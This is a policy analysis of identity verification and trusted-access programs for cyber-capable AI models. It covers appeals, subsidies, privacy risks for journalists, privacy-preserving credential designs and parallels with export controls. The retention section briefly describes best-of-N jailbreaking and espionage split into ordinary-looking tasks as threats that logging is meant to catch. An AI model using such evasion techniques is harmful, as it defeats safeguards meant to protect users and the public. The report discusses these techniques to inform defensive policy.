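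### Refusals and appeals

Anthropic lets applicants reapply after seven days and recommends doing so if they have stronger evidence. Applicants can't edit an application after submitting it, so a simple mistake can delay them by a week plus the time for another review. Refused applicants can still use the general models. Anthropic doesn't promise to explain a refusal. It may, at its discretion, withdraw access for activity that violates its policies.

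OpenAI is stricter. Some applicants can retry the identity check, but if an account stays ineligible, OpenAI says its support staff can't override the decision, grant access or give details of the checks behind it.

#### What happened in August

On August 19, 2026, several people with Daybreak Blue reported on OpenAI's forum that their access had disappeared without notice. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, OpenAI blamed a technical issue that affected "a limited set of users" and asked them to verify again. Some who tried were refused. One reported being unable to try again after three failed attempts. Another wrote that support had confirmed the technical issue but couldn't restore the earlier result.

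OpenAI later apologized and called the problem its own error, but said those affected would have to reapply under current rules, with no guarantee of approval. It hasn't said how many people lost or regained access.

Forum posts come mostly from people with problems, so they can't show how common wrongful refusals are. OpenAI says it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected accounts, but it doesn't explain what went wrong. The original fault may have approved people who should have failed, in which case some of the later refusals were correct. Users can't tell whether their own refusals were correct, because OpenAI won't give them reasons.

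One user in the other thread had recorded the data his browser exchanged with OpenAI, which listed his account and plan as eligible but his verification as failed. He asked OpenAI to compare Persona's final result with the one in its own records, not to approve him or explain its criteria. By his account, support kept replying that it couldn't override decisions.

#### What a fair appeal would contain

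A company has good reason not to tell a refused applicant exactly which signal raised suspicion, because an attacker could fix that signal and reapply. A right to unlimited reviews would also let attackers in. In the earlier example, the check refused 950 attackers and admitted 50. If all 950 appealed and the appeal had the same 5% error rate, about 48 more would get in.

An appeal should therefore look for errors or consider new evidence instead of simply repeating the check. A fair one would include:

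- **A general reason.** The company could say that a document was unreadable, the region was unsupported, the evidence of security work was too weak or the application raised a security concern. The first three would tell an attacker little and could save an honest applicant weeks.
- **A check of the records.** Someone would confirm that the verification company's result matches the AI company's own.
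- **A different reviewer.** This person would need the power to change the decision, which OpenAI's support staff lack.
- **A deadline.** Two weeks would be reasonable for a new applicant, and a day or two for a defender who loses access during an incident.
- **Protection from the company's own errors.** If the company removes access by mistake, it should restore it during the review unless it has evidence of misuse or now doubts the original approval. Attempts that failed because of the error shouldn't count against the user.
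- **Published results.** The number of appeals and reversals would show whether the process corrects anything.

This would take the companies staff time, but less than reviewing every application by hand. It would matter most to small applicants, who are less likely to have an account manager to call.

### Subsidies and pilots

In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to defenders with few resources, starting in the United States, with the aim that they use it within six months. Those eligible include water and power utilities, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The money is credit for OpenAI's own products, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. If OpenAI divided it equally among the 45,000 smallest US water systems, each would get about $22,000 in credits, which it couldn't spend on wages.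 The six-month target also favors organizations that already have staff ready to use the credits. According to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

OpenAI also promises training and technical support. It has a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which helps thousands of US public bodies share information about threats and respond to attacks. The pilot combines Daybreak access with guided training and hands-on help, and participants learn to confirm findings, decide which matter most and coordinate repairs. This would suit the rural utility well if it is publicly owned and gets a place. Pogorelec notes that OpenAI hasn't said how many organizations will take part.

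Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund is narrower, giving Claude credits to organizations that help open-source projects find and fix flaws. The utility and the freelancer are unlikely to qualify. The nonprofit might qualify if it repaired an open-source tool that many human-rights groups use, but the fund is starting with a few large grants, which will probably favor bigger organizations.

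In October, Anthropic (2026) introduced two more forms of help. One is OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly checks open-source projects that sign up. Its reports go to maintainers without human review and may contain mistakes, so volunteers have to separate real flaws from false alarms. Constantin reports that Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000.

The other offer, the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that protect industrial equipment. Its eleven founding partners include Dragos, CrowdStrike and Deloitte. A small utility could benefit if one of them already serves it. But Anthropic hasn't said who will pay for the computing, and it isn't clear how the partners will test repairs without interrupting service.

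The US government is testing a similar approach in Texas. Its six-month pilot, Project Watershed 250, offers water utilities free AI tools, simulated attacks and help from private experts (Abdullahi, 2026, *Project Watershed 250 Tests Texas Water Cyber Defenses*). The results will inform a possible national expansion (Sabin, 2026, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*).

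#### Who has used these offers

The available figures contain little information about small organizations. In September, OpenAI counted 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces in Daybreak, and gave cybersecurity companies, defense organizations and law enforcement as examples. It also said that the utilities at a meeting that week served more than half of the US population, which suggests that large utilities were well represented.

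Reports differ on whether states have received help through Anthropic's government program or only been offered it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure*, writes that the company has offered models and support to more than half of US states. Constantin writes that the company has given those states the models and support. Neither reports how many states used the help or what they fixed.

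The best account of actual use comes from OpenAI's earlier offer of up to $1 million in credits and assistance after attacks on US water systems. OpenAI says teams used this help to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm that the fixes worked while water kept flowing. That shows the help can be useful in an emergency, but OpenAI doesn't say how many utilities took part or how large they were.

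Groups that serve activists and journalists could provide better evidence about applicants like the nonprofit. Access Now runs a digital-security helpline, the CyberPeace Institute matches nonprofits with volunteer experts, and Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto investigates spyware. They could report how long approval took, which tasks the models still refused and whether client work needed a second application.

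### The rules or the lack of people

Small organizations might benefit less than large ones because verification keeps them out, or because they don't have the people to use the access they get. We could separate these explanations by imagining that both companies dropped verification.

The utility's situation would hardly change, because it could already get access and would still have two overworked employees. Kramer and colleagues write that about 80% of US water systems lack even basic security practices, a weakness that attackers exploited in 12 states this summer. The official advice afterward included disconnecting control equipment from the internet where possible and using strong passwords. Someone has to carry out these steps, but they don't require an advanced AI model.

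The freelancer and the nonprofit would benefit from access immediately because they already have the skills, the clients and a list of tasks that ordinary models may refuse. Their main obstacles are the rules on region, certification and clients.

Staff shortages probably explain more of the problem, because there are tens of thousands of small utilities and far fewer specialist nonprofits. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes a long-standing shortage of money, staff and time among infrastructure operators. Even the well-resourced members of Project Glasswing found flaws faster than they could fix them, so a two-person team is unlikely to keep up on its own. Anthropic acknowledges that the members' work hasn't reduced the risk enough.

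Counting organizations understates the harm done by the rules, because a single nonprofit may protect dozens of groups that powerful governments want to spy on, and those groups may have nobody else to ask for help. The two explanations also overlap, since preparing an application, moving software off API keys and collecting evidence all take staff time, and the nonprofit would meet the certification rule if it could afford to hire one more certified tester.

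### Remedies

Credits alone wouldn't remove any of the three applicants' main obstacles. Three other remedies would each help some of them.

#### Sponsorship by a vouching organization

A vouching organization could confirm facts that a small applicant struggles to prove. MS-ISAC already works with thousands of public bodies and could confirm that a utility is real and that a particular employee runs its security. A network of digital-security helplines could do the same for a nonprofit. The network could also read a confidential test report and describe its quality to Anthropic, so the nonprofit wouldn't have to send the report.

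This would help the nonprofit more than the utility, which can already pass. It could also help the freelancer show that she is a serious researcher, but it couldn't overcome a regional ban.

AI companies could make sponsors less wary of unfamiliar applicants by limiting how many people each sponsor can vouch for and penalizing sponsors only for careless checks. Sponsors would also need money for the work, or they would have the same staffing problem as the organizations they vouch for.

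#### Shared access through a service provider

A security company can pass verification once and then use the model on behalf of many small clients. This arrangement best suits the rural utility, because the company supplies both the access and the people who act on the results. Anthropic's managed-service route permits it, and OpenAI's partners have announced more than 35 products and services based on its cyber models.

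But OpenAI describes those products as serving enterprise defenders, and a utility with 3,000 customers may not be able to afford them. The $1 billion would probably do more for the smallest utilities if some of it paid for a technician to visit them. The Texas pilot is closer to this, but it lasts only six months, and Kramer and colleagues argue that it doesn't address the causes of the problem. They also describe a Senate bill that would set security standards for water systems and dedicate $600 million a year to water security.

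With shared access, the provider sees its clients' sensitive data, and one stolen provider account could expose many clients. Human-rights groups might not trust a large contractor that also works for governments. A nonprofit is the natural provider for them, so Anthropic could help dozens of groups by approving one charity. It could start by stating that free help for other organizations qualifies as a managed service and by reviewing the tier and the service together.

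#### Evidence matched to an applicant's means

An AI company can require the same level of skill and responsibility from everyone while accepting different kinds of proof. Anthropic already does this to some extent. In-house teams can show public research instead of certificates, and infrastructure operators can cite a security obligation that applies to their sector. The smallest applicants can still be left out. For example, many small water systems fall outside the US Environmental Protection Agency's authority, so they may have no security obligation to cite.

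Anthropic could let the nonprofit's uncertified testers complete a supervised practical exercise in place of the second certificate, and let a client confirm the charity's work in a private call rather than in a written reference. The freelancer could support an application for client work with published malware analyses instead of a company officer's signature.

Attackers could exploit easier evidence requirements, and a skilled attacker would pass a practical exercise. But a certificate has the same weakness, since it also proves skill, not good intentions. To limit the damage from mistaken approvals, Anthropic could start these applicants with two or three approved users, a short list of permitted clients and a review after 90 days. This approach requires more human judgment per application, so it is better suited to the small number of specialists who need advanced access than to the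 tens of thousands of utilities that don't.

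## What verification costs journalists and others in privacy

Every check that gives a small organization access also leaves a record. Part of it identifies the applicant through a passport image, a selfie and sometimes a face template, which is a set of measurements that software uses to recognize a face. The rest shows what she later asked the model. If an activist works under a false name, her passport reveals her real one. A reporter's name is already on her articles, so her passport alone reveals little, but a record that links her name to her prompts can show which documents she had and when.

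### Where the identity documents go

Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona to check individuals. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona collects and holds the ID image and selfie, while Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them. Anthropic doesn't copy the images to its own systems, but its staff can open the records on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal. OpenAI's applicants go through a government ID check, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and a review of signals such as device health, according to the trade publication Biometric Update.

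The table follows each item for someone who applies to Anthropic.

| Item | Who controls it | How long it lasts | Who else can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID image and selfie | Anthropic sets the rules; Persona stores the images | No published period | Authorities with valid legal process |
| Face template | Anthropic, through its instructions to Persona | Until the check ends, or up to three years after the person's last contact with Persona | Authorities with a warrant or subpoena |
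| Prompts and answers on Mythos and Fable models | Anthropic | At least 30 days by default | Authorities with legal process, and in some other cases |
| Prompts and answers flagged as violations | Anthropic | Up to two years; safety scores up to seven | Approved Anthropic reviewers; authorities as above |

The Miami Herald, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic's spokesperson didn't say when Persona deletes the documents. Roblox, a gaming platform that also uses Persona, says it deletes users' images immediately after processing. Anthropic needs to keep some record longer to recognize banned users who apply again, but it could still publish a limit on how long it keeps that record.

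Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* sets the three-year maximum for face scans. Persona may also compare an applicant's details with outside sources, including credit bureaus, mobile operators and national ID registries. It says it never tells these sources why it is asking, but a query to a government registry could still alert officials that someone is checking a dissident's identity. Persona says the available checks vary by country, so an applicant can't tell from the policy whether her checks will involve her own government.

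Persona lists 20 subcontractors, including three of its own affiliates. Ten are necessary for every client, for things like cloud storage and databases. Whether the other ten are used depends on the services a client chooses. Anthropic and OpenAI are in this second group, for "data extraction and analysis", so an AI model may read some applicants' documents. The list doesn't show which clients use that option.

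Anthropic promises to share verification data outside this circle only when valid legal process requires it. Its general privacy policy is looser. The version that took effect on July 8, 2026, reproduced by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, lets Anthropic give personal data to authorities or other third parties if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to obey the law, prevent serious harm, address illegal activity or enforce its own terms. The previous version was hardly narrower, since it already let Anthropic disclose data to assist in investigations.

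According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the July changes apply to the Free, Pro and Max plans but not to Team or Enterprise. A freelance reporter on Pro therefore has weaker terms than a newsroom that negotiates its own contract. She also can't be sure that the narrower promise about ID documents would override the general policy.

### Where the prompts go

CVP members must accept data retention and human review of automated flags unless their organization has an exemption. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires data from Mythos and Fable models to be kept for at least 30 days, then deleted automatically unless there is a safety investigation or a legal duty to keep it. A freelancer on a consumer plan may also want to check her training settings, because Anthropic keeps chats for five years if she lets it use them to improve Claude.

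If automated systems flag a chat as a violation of the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the chat for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven. The same limits apply to organizations' accounts. On consumer plans, Anthropic may use flagged chats to improve its models even if the user has opted out of training.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, nobody at the company can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after a flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. These controls protect reporters from snooping by employees, but they don't prevent a court from ordering Anthropic to hand over conversations.

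The 30-day limit helps against a slow investigation. If a ministry starts looking for a leaker six weeks after the reporter's upload, Anthropic should already have deleted an unflagged conversation, but it could still have a flagged one. Malware analysis probably triggers more flags than most work. If each session had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, a reporter with 100 sessions would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) that at least one was kept for up to two years.

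### The case for retention, and who gets an exemption

Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. An espionage campaign can also consist of tasks that each look ordinary. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that stolen credentials are hard to detect without a record of normal use. The argument is strong because an identity check doesn't stop these threats.

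But it is an argument for analyzing requests together, which doesn't require the AI company to hold readable copies. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system the company previewed in August. The customer keeps the prompts on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores them under encryption keys that only the customer has. Automated systems look for patterns and send OpenAI the category and severity of an alert, without the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's retention rule.

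Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which also lets a customer store the data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems still analyze the data, but their alerts go to the customer, whose staff review them. At the start of December, the CVP rules still described EFS as not yet generally available.

Until then, Anthropic offers some organizations a temporary exemption for Fable models. A CVP member with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use every model in the program with zero data retention, but only for internal work. Real-time filters still run, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement. At OpenAI, an approved organization can use GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention if it sets up Private Safety Processing. Whatever the arrangement, OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting, which matters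 for a reporter with a large leaked archive.

These exemptions suit large companies best. Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Anthropic's examples of the industries involved include law and healthcare but not journalism. The service is free, but customers who use their own cloud accounts pay for storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that they must also assign staff to handle the queue of alerts.

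A newsroom could ask for an exemption from data retention. Anthropic says these exemptions are for organizations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make retention difficult, and a promise to protect a source looks like such an obligation. A freelancer has no organization through which to ask. The helpline may not benefit either, because zero retention covers only internal use and the helpline's volunteer examines other people's phones.

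### Why journalists are a distinct case

A reporter might need restricted capabilities to examine spyware on a source's phone, study leaked files or test a company's claims about its products. The rules fit the first task best, because the phone's owner can give permission and both companies include malware analysis in their entry tiers.

Leaked files are harder, because a company whose files have leaked won't give a reporter the authorization that OpenAI requires. Anthropic makes users of its consumer plans responsible for having the rights or permission for whatever they upload. Reporters don't need a verified tier for ordinary reading and summarizing, but they might need one to check files for hidden malware or tracking code.

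The same rule applies to tests of a company's claims that involve probing its systems without consent. A reporter who wants to test an AI company's own safeguards must also tell the company who she is before she can find out what a verified tier will do for a dishonest user. Her test prompts would then look like violations, and the company could withdraw her access.

Details that seem harmless can expose a source. Suppose 40 employees opened an internal memo before a newspaper published it, but only five had opened it by March 3, when the reporter uploaded it to an AI service to check for tracking code. Anyone who gets the upload record can cut the list of suspects from 40 to five, even if the reporter never typed the source's name. A court could order the AI company to hand over the record without the reporter's cooperation, and she might not learn of the order in time to object.

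An ordinary account that a reporter pays for by card could expose her source in much the same way. Verification makes the link to her legal name more certain, and the CVP makes retention harder to avoid. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* lists "easier and more accurate user correlation and activity tracking" among the expected benefits for Anthropic, but this is the main drawback for a reporter with a confidential source.

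### Who could certify a journalist

Anthropic doesn't list journalists among the people suited to Defense Access, and OpenAI describes individual Daybreak applicants by their plan, security key and identity check rather than by profession. Neither company therefore invites reporters to apply or bars them from applying.

The simplest route is for the newsroom to apply. At Anthropic, the person who submits an organization's application shows an ID, and an administrator can add colleagues later without a new application. One editor or security specialist could therefore apply for the whole newsroom and keep reporters' passports out of Persona's database. Anthropic would still have the reporters' account details and, unless an exemption applied, their prompts.

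Freelancers need someone else to confirm their work. A press association could do it, but if its approval became the only way to get access, it would in effect issue press licenses. Whoever controlled the association could then decide who counts as a journalist, and a government could pressure it to drop critics of the government.

An AI company can avoid this by accepting confirmation from any one of several independent certifiers, such as press associations, press-freedom groups, universities and newsrooms. Certifiers should confirm the work an applicant does rather than her professional status. For example, a certifier might write that she has published two investigations of spyware and knows how to handle suspicious files safely. An applicant whom every certifier turns down should still be able to submit her published work directly to the company. Governments should have no part in the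 decision.

A spyware operator could exploit loose standards by running a plausible news site for a few months. A journalist's certificate should therefore count toward access to malware analysis but not exploit development, which few reporters need.

### What has gone wrong with identity data

In the clearest case of harm, hackers got the government IDs of about 70,000 users of the chat platform Discord in 2025, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Biometric Update reports that the images came from appeals over users' ages and that the leak was at Discord's customer-service vendor, not its age-check provider.

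So the weak point was human review of disputed cases. Anthropic's rule that staff view documents on Persona's platform, without copying them, should reduce this risk if staff follow it. But a better appeals process, which small applicants need, would also expose more passports to more people. Reviewers should see only the document in dispute, and the company should delete it soon after the decision.

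On February 16, 2026, three security researchers described source maps that anyone could open on a Persona test site. Source maps turn a web page's compressed code back into readable code. Gioino (2026) reported that nearly 2,500 files were accessible at an address authorized for US government use. The files showed that Persona's software could compare faces with watchlists and screen for politically exposed persons, meaning officials and others whom banks treat as a corruption risk.

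Persona confirmed that the code was exposed. Writing for the company in *Post-incident review*, Harris (2026) said that it disabled the site within an hour of learning of the researchers' post, and that the exposure included no secrets or customer data. According to Malwarebytes' *[updated] Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026), Persona also said that the test site was separate from its live systems, that no client uses all 269 possible checks and that it doesn't work with any federal agency.

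Other points remain allegations. One of the researchers, who writes as vmfunc, complained that Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, ignored a reference to "openai-watchlistdb" in his first reply. The name suggests a screening database connected with OpenAI, but it doesn't show whose details the database held or what OpenAI did with the results. A watchlist could be routine, since banks also screen customers against sanctions lists.

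PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the researchers had also asked why Persona's code contained a three-year limit when OpenAI said it kept biometric data for one year. These figures needn't conflict, because Persona's policy sets three years as the maximum for face scans and lets each client choose a shorter period. OpenAI and Anthropic could answer many of these questions by publishing which checks they turn on and how long they keep each result.

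Some Claude users also objected to Persona because Founders Fund, which Peter Thiel co-founded, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, as saying that Thiel has no role in the company's operations or decisions. The investment is not evidence that Thiel can see applicants' data.

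Legal remedies for a leak may be weak, and a leaked face template can't be replaced like a password. An Illinois law sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 for each violation by companies that collect face data without proper consent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action under that law. But Persona's terms require US residents to waive class actions, including those over face scans and some against Persona's clients. If courts enforce the waiver, each person would have to sue alone for a few thousand dollars.

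### Less revealing designs

An AI company can learn less about its users and still keep some control, though it gives up a different part of it with each of the following designs.

#### Vouching without a name

A vouching organization, such as a press association, can check a reporter's passport itself and give the AI company only an account number and a statement that its holder qualifies. A legal order to the AI company would then produce the number but no name. Investigators would have to seek the name from the association, which has more reason to fight an order.

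The AI company couldn't identify an attacker quickly because it would need the association's help. It also couldn't tell whether a banned user had returned through a different association. The associations could check by comparing their records, but that would create a shared list of journalists that would be worth stealing.

#### Proof of a single fact

Persona's *Your identity matters. So does your privacy* describes a product called Checkpoint, which confirms one attribute, such as being over a certain age, without passing on the rest of the person's identity. A similar check could tell an AI company that someone is an approved malware researcher without revealing her name. Persona would still see her name and documents, and with Checkpoint, Persona decides how to handle the documents.

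A blind signature goes further by preventing the issuer from linking a credential to its later use. It works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. In a toy version, each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The press association publishes the exponent 3 and keeps the exponent 7 secret.

1. The reporter picks a token, 4, and a secret blinding number, 8. She computes 4 × 8³, which leaves 2, and sends the 2 to the association.
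2. The association checks that she is a journalist and signs by computing 2⁷, which leaves 29.
3. She removes the blinding by dividing 29 by 8. The answer is 16, because 8 × 16 = 128, which leaves 29.
4. She gives the AI company the token 4 and the signature 16. The company checks that 16³ leaves 4.

Only the association could have produced that signature, but it saw only 2 and 29, so it can't recognize 4 and 16 later. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and extra steps to guard against forgery.

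In this basic form, nobody can find out who misused a credential, and an honest-looking member could sell hers. The company could limit each member to one credential and ban it after misuse, but this works only if the association doesn't issue her another. Members also have less privacy in practice than in the mathematics. If only three reporters hold such credentials, the company can guess who is asking, and a prompt that contains a reporter's notes identifies her anyway.

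#### Logs under the customer's control

EFS and Private Safety Processing protect the text of prompts, which matters more to a reporter than her name. If the newsroom holds the logs, an investigator who wants them has to go to the newsroom, whose lawyers can contest the demand. The newsroom also becomes responsible for protecting the logs from hackers.

The drawback is that customers investigate themselves. A newsroom will want to catch a thief who has stolen a reporter's login, but a customer that is a front for a spyware company would ignore the alerts. OpenAI's version reduces this problem because OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can decide whether to act. However, OpenAI can't read the text to see whether the alert was a mistake, so an honest newsroom may have to choose between showing OpenAI its prompts and losing an appeal.

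A press-freedom group could review alerts for several small newsrooms under a duty of confidentiality. That would solve the staffing problem and add an outside check, though the newsrooms would have to trust the group with their most sensitive work.

#### Identity in escrow

With escrow, a third party holds the user's encrypted identity and opens it only after proof of serious abuse. The system can split the key among a press association, an independent lawyer and the AI company so that any two of them, but no one alone, can recover it.

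Suppose the key is 20. The system picks a random slope, 7, and gives the holders 27, 34 and 41, which are points on a straight line that starts at 20. Any two points fix the line and reveal the 20. One point alone fits countless lines. (Real systems again use remainders, so that a single share gives away nothing at all.)

Escrow preserves more accountability than an anonymous credential because the holders can still identify an attacker. Their decision takes time, which matters when an intrusion lasts only hours, though the company can suspend the account while they decide. Escrow also depends on the holders' resistance to pressure. A court with power over two of them could order them to open an innocent reporter's file, so the holders should be in different countries.

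The holders also need evidence of abuse, and under zero retention the AI company may have only an alert. A victim's own records could provide that evidence if they show which account the attacker used. Otherwise the holders would have to either open files on suspicion or protect attackers along with reporters.

For the most sensitive leaks, a newsroom can avoid all of these records by running an open-weight model on its own computer, disconnected from the internet. No company would then learn its reporters' names or see their prompts. The newsroom would need suitable hardware and would have to accept a less capable model. Forrester expects some users to respond to ID checks by hosting their own models. Attackers could do the same, and no company would be able to stop them.

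## What export controls show about screening users

Governments screened buyers of dual-use technology long before AI companies did. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technical information that have both civilian and military uses. Since 2022, its rules have covered some hacking tools. BIS had proposed a stricter version in 2015, but security researchers objected so strongly that the US government renegotiated the underlying agreement with its allies.

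### Licenses, exceptions and red flags

An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of controlled item a code. The code and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a license, which is BIS's permission to send the item to a particular recipient. If so, the exporter checks for a license exception, a standing permission for anyone who meets its conditions. Some exceptions require no application.

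Exporters must also consider who will receive the item and what they will do with it. BIS publishes KYC guidance with a list of red flags, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that an exporter who notices a red flag has a duty to ask questions. The exporter can't escape that duty by "self-blinding", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the intended use.

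If an engineer in Boston shows controlled source code or technical information to a foreign colleague, US law generally treats this as an export to the colleague's home country, because he could take the knowledge back with him. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Nationality therefore matters even within a single office or laboratory. The June 2026 order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 similarly barred foreign nationals from using them.

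### The attempt to control intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries (41 in 2015) that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control. Each member then writes its own rules. In 2013, the group added tools for "intrusion software", roughly malware and exploits that get past a device's defenses to take data or run an outsider's instructions. The new controls covered the systems that generate, operate or deliver intrusion software and the technical information needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

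In May 2015, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed export rules in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Exporters would have needed a license for every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions, even for some ordinary penetration-testing products. BIS promised to look favorably on some recipients, such as US companies' subsidiaries in most countries. But it would normally have refused a license for anything that supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

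Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, warned that the company might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses, because the rules could cover emails, bug reports and conversations among its engineers in different countries. BIS estimated that each application would take 58 minutes, so 10,000 applications would take about 9,700 hours, or nearly five years of one person's full-time work. Engineers might also have had to wait for a license before discussing a repair.

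Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, advised many graduate students from abroad, so the deemed-export rule could have applied to conversations in his own lab. He also listed defensive tools that the wording seemed to cover, including sandboxes, which are sealed environments where analysts run malware to see what it does.

Others read the proposal more narrowly. BIS said people could still send samples of exploits abroad without a license. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) argued that the controls didn't restrict researching, developing or selling exploits. EFF blamed the US draft rather than the international agreement, noting that the UK's version didn't restrict vulnerability reporting.

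Bratus replied that samples aren't enough. Researchers also need to explain to each other how an attack works and how to find similar ones. Anyone who understands such an explanation can write a new exploit, so BIS faced a dual-use dilemma.

The draft also gave researchers a bad incentive to publish exploits rather than report them privately. Export rules don't apply to published information, so a researcher could have posted an exploit for everyone, including attackers, without a license, but might have needed one to send the same details privately to a foreign manufacturer.

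BIS received almost 300 comments and dropped the proposal. The US government then renegotiated the text in 2016 and 2017. According to the Federal Register (2021), where BIS published its next attempt, the Wassenaar members agreed on three main changes in December 2017:

- They narrowed the description of the controlled systems, using the term "command and control", to focus on tools that people can use maliciously.
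- They exempted technical information that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
- They exempted products that only provide basic software updates.

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them, so that they can fix it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. Both exemptions depend on whether the recipient is responsible for the fix or the response, and the sender needs no credentials.

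The 2015 proposal never took effect, so nobody knows how much research it would have stopped. But when BIS asked for comments on the revised version in 2021, it received only 12.

### Who can use the cybersecurity exception

The revised US rules took effect in March 2022, and BIS amended them that May. Their License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) covers items that are still controlled, such as software for commanding intrusion tools and some equipment for monitoring internet traffic. The table summarizes the text in force in August 2026, from *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Country Group D contains countries that raise concerns such as weapons proliferation. Subgroup D:1 is for national security concerns and D:5 is for US arms embargoes.

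| Recipient | Does ACE apply? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in the most heavily restricted countries (Groups E:1 and E:2) | No |
| A government body in Group D, or someone acting for one | No, with narrow exceptions for police and national incident-response teams in a few partner countries |
| A company, nonprofit or individual in D:1 or D:5 | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or, for intrusion tools, if the recipient is a bank or other financial company, an insurer, a civil medical institution or a US subsidiary |
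| A foreign national who sees the technology as a deemed export | Yes, unless they come from an E:1 or E:2 country or act for a restricted government |
| Most other recipients | Yes |

No recipient qualifies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system without its owner's authorization. OpenAI's definition of cyber abuse is very similar. BIS later added the same condition to its exception for encryption products so that exporters could not avoid the condition by adding encryption to a hacking tool.

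Exporters decide for themselves whether they qualify for ACE, and BIS doesn't require any paperwork to use it. BIS's 2021 estimates imply that ACE would cover about 1,870 shipments a year and that another 170, or one in twelve of the total, would need a license.

Suppose the helpline volunteer works in the United States and figures out how spyware took over a client's phone. The export rules exempt vulnerability disclosure, so she can send her analysis to the phone maker's engineers abroad. They also exempt incident response, so she can send it to a technician in another country who is cleaning an infected phone. Neither exemption clearly covers teaching a human-rights group a private course on how such spyware works, though any parts of the course she publishes are free of export control.

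If that group is in a D:1 country, it also can't receive a controlled penetration-testing tool under ACE for routine tests of its own network, although a bank in the same country can. Like the AI companies' programs, ACE is easiest for established institutions to use.

Some companies and researchers still found the rules hard to follow. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called ACE "highly fact-specific" and said it would probably help with only a narrow set of exports. One company objected that exporters would have to check whether a foreign bug hunter had government ties before talking to them. BIS agreed in the Federal Register (2022) that such checks would sometimes be necessary, but kept the requirement to prevent hostile governments from getting the tools through intermediaries.

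### What chip exporters' checks catch

AI chip smuggling provides more evidence about how people get around screening, because smugglers can make enough money to invest in deception. Avellar and Grunewald report that exporters usually collect a customer's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements. Some also compare these with a business register. These checks can stop a customer on a US restricted list that applies under its own name, or one that invents a company and never registers it.

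These checks are much weaker against a real company that hides who owns it. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose closer checks for high-risk sales. The exporter would identify the customer's owners, directors and intended use of the chips, then use specialized software to search for links to restricted companies. Independent auditors could confirm that exporters had done this.

The researchers rate even these enhanced checks as only "Medium" in effectiveness, so a sophisticated buyer can still get around them. They give a "Low" rating to comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business, because a moderately well-funded adversary could defeat it. Such an adversary could use a front company in the right line of business. The ratings are judgments rather than test results, but they are discouraging for AI companies, whose legitimacy checks partly rely on the same comparison.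 A new front company would find it harder to provide the proof of past security work that Anthropic demands.

Exporters also lose track of chips after the first sale. Nvidia sells partly through distributors, who supply a large network of resellers. Nvidia and the companies that build servers aren't liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew the reseller planned to divert the chips. The reseller is liable under US law even if it is foreign, but US investigators may struggle to get its records.

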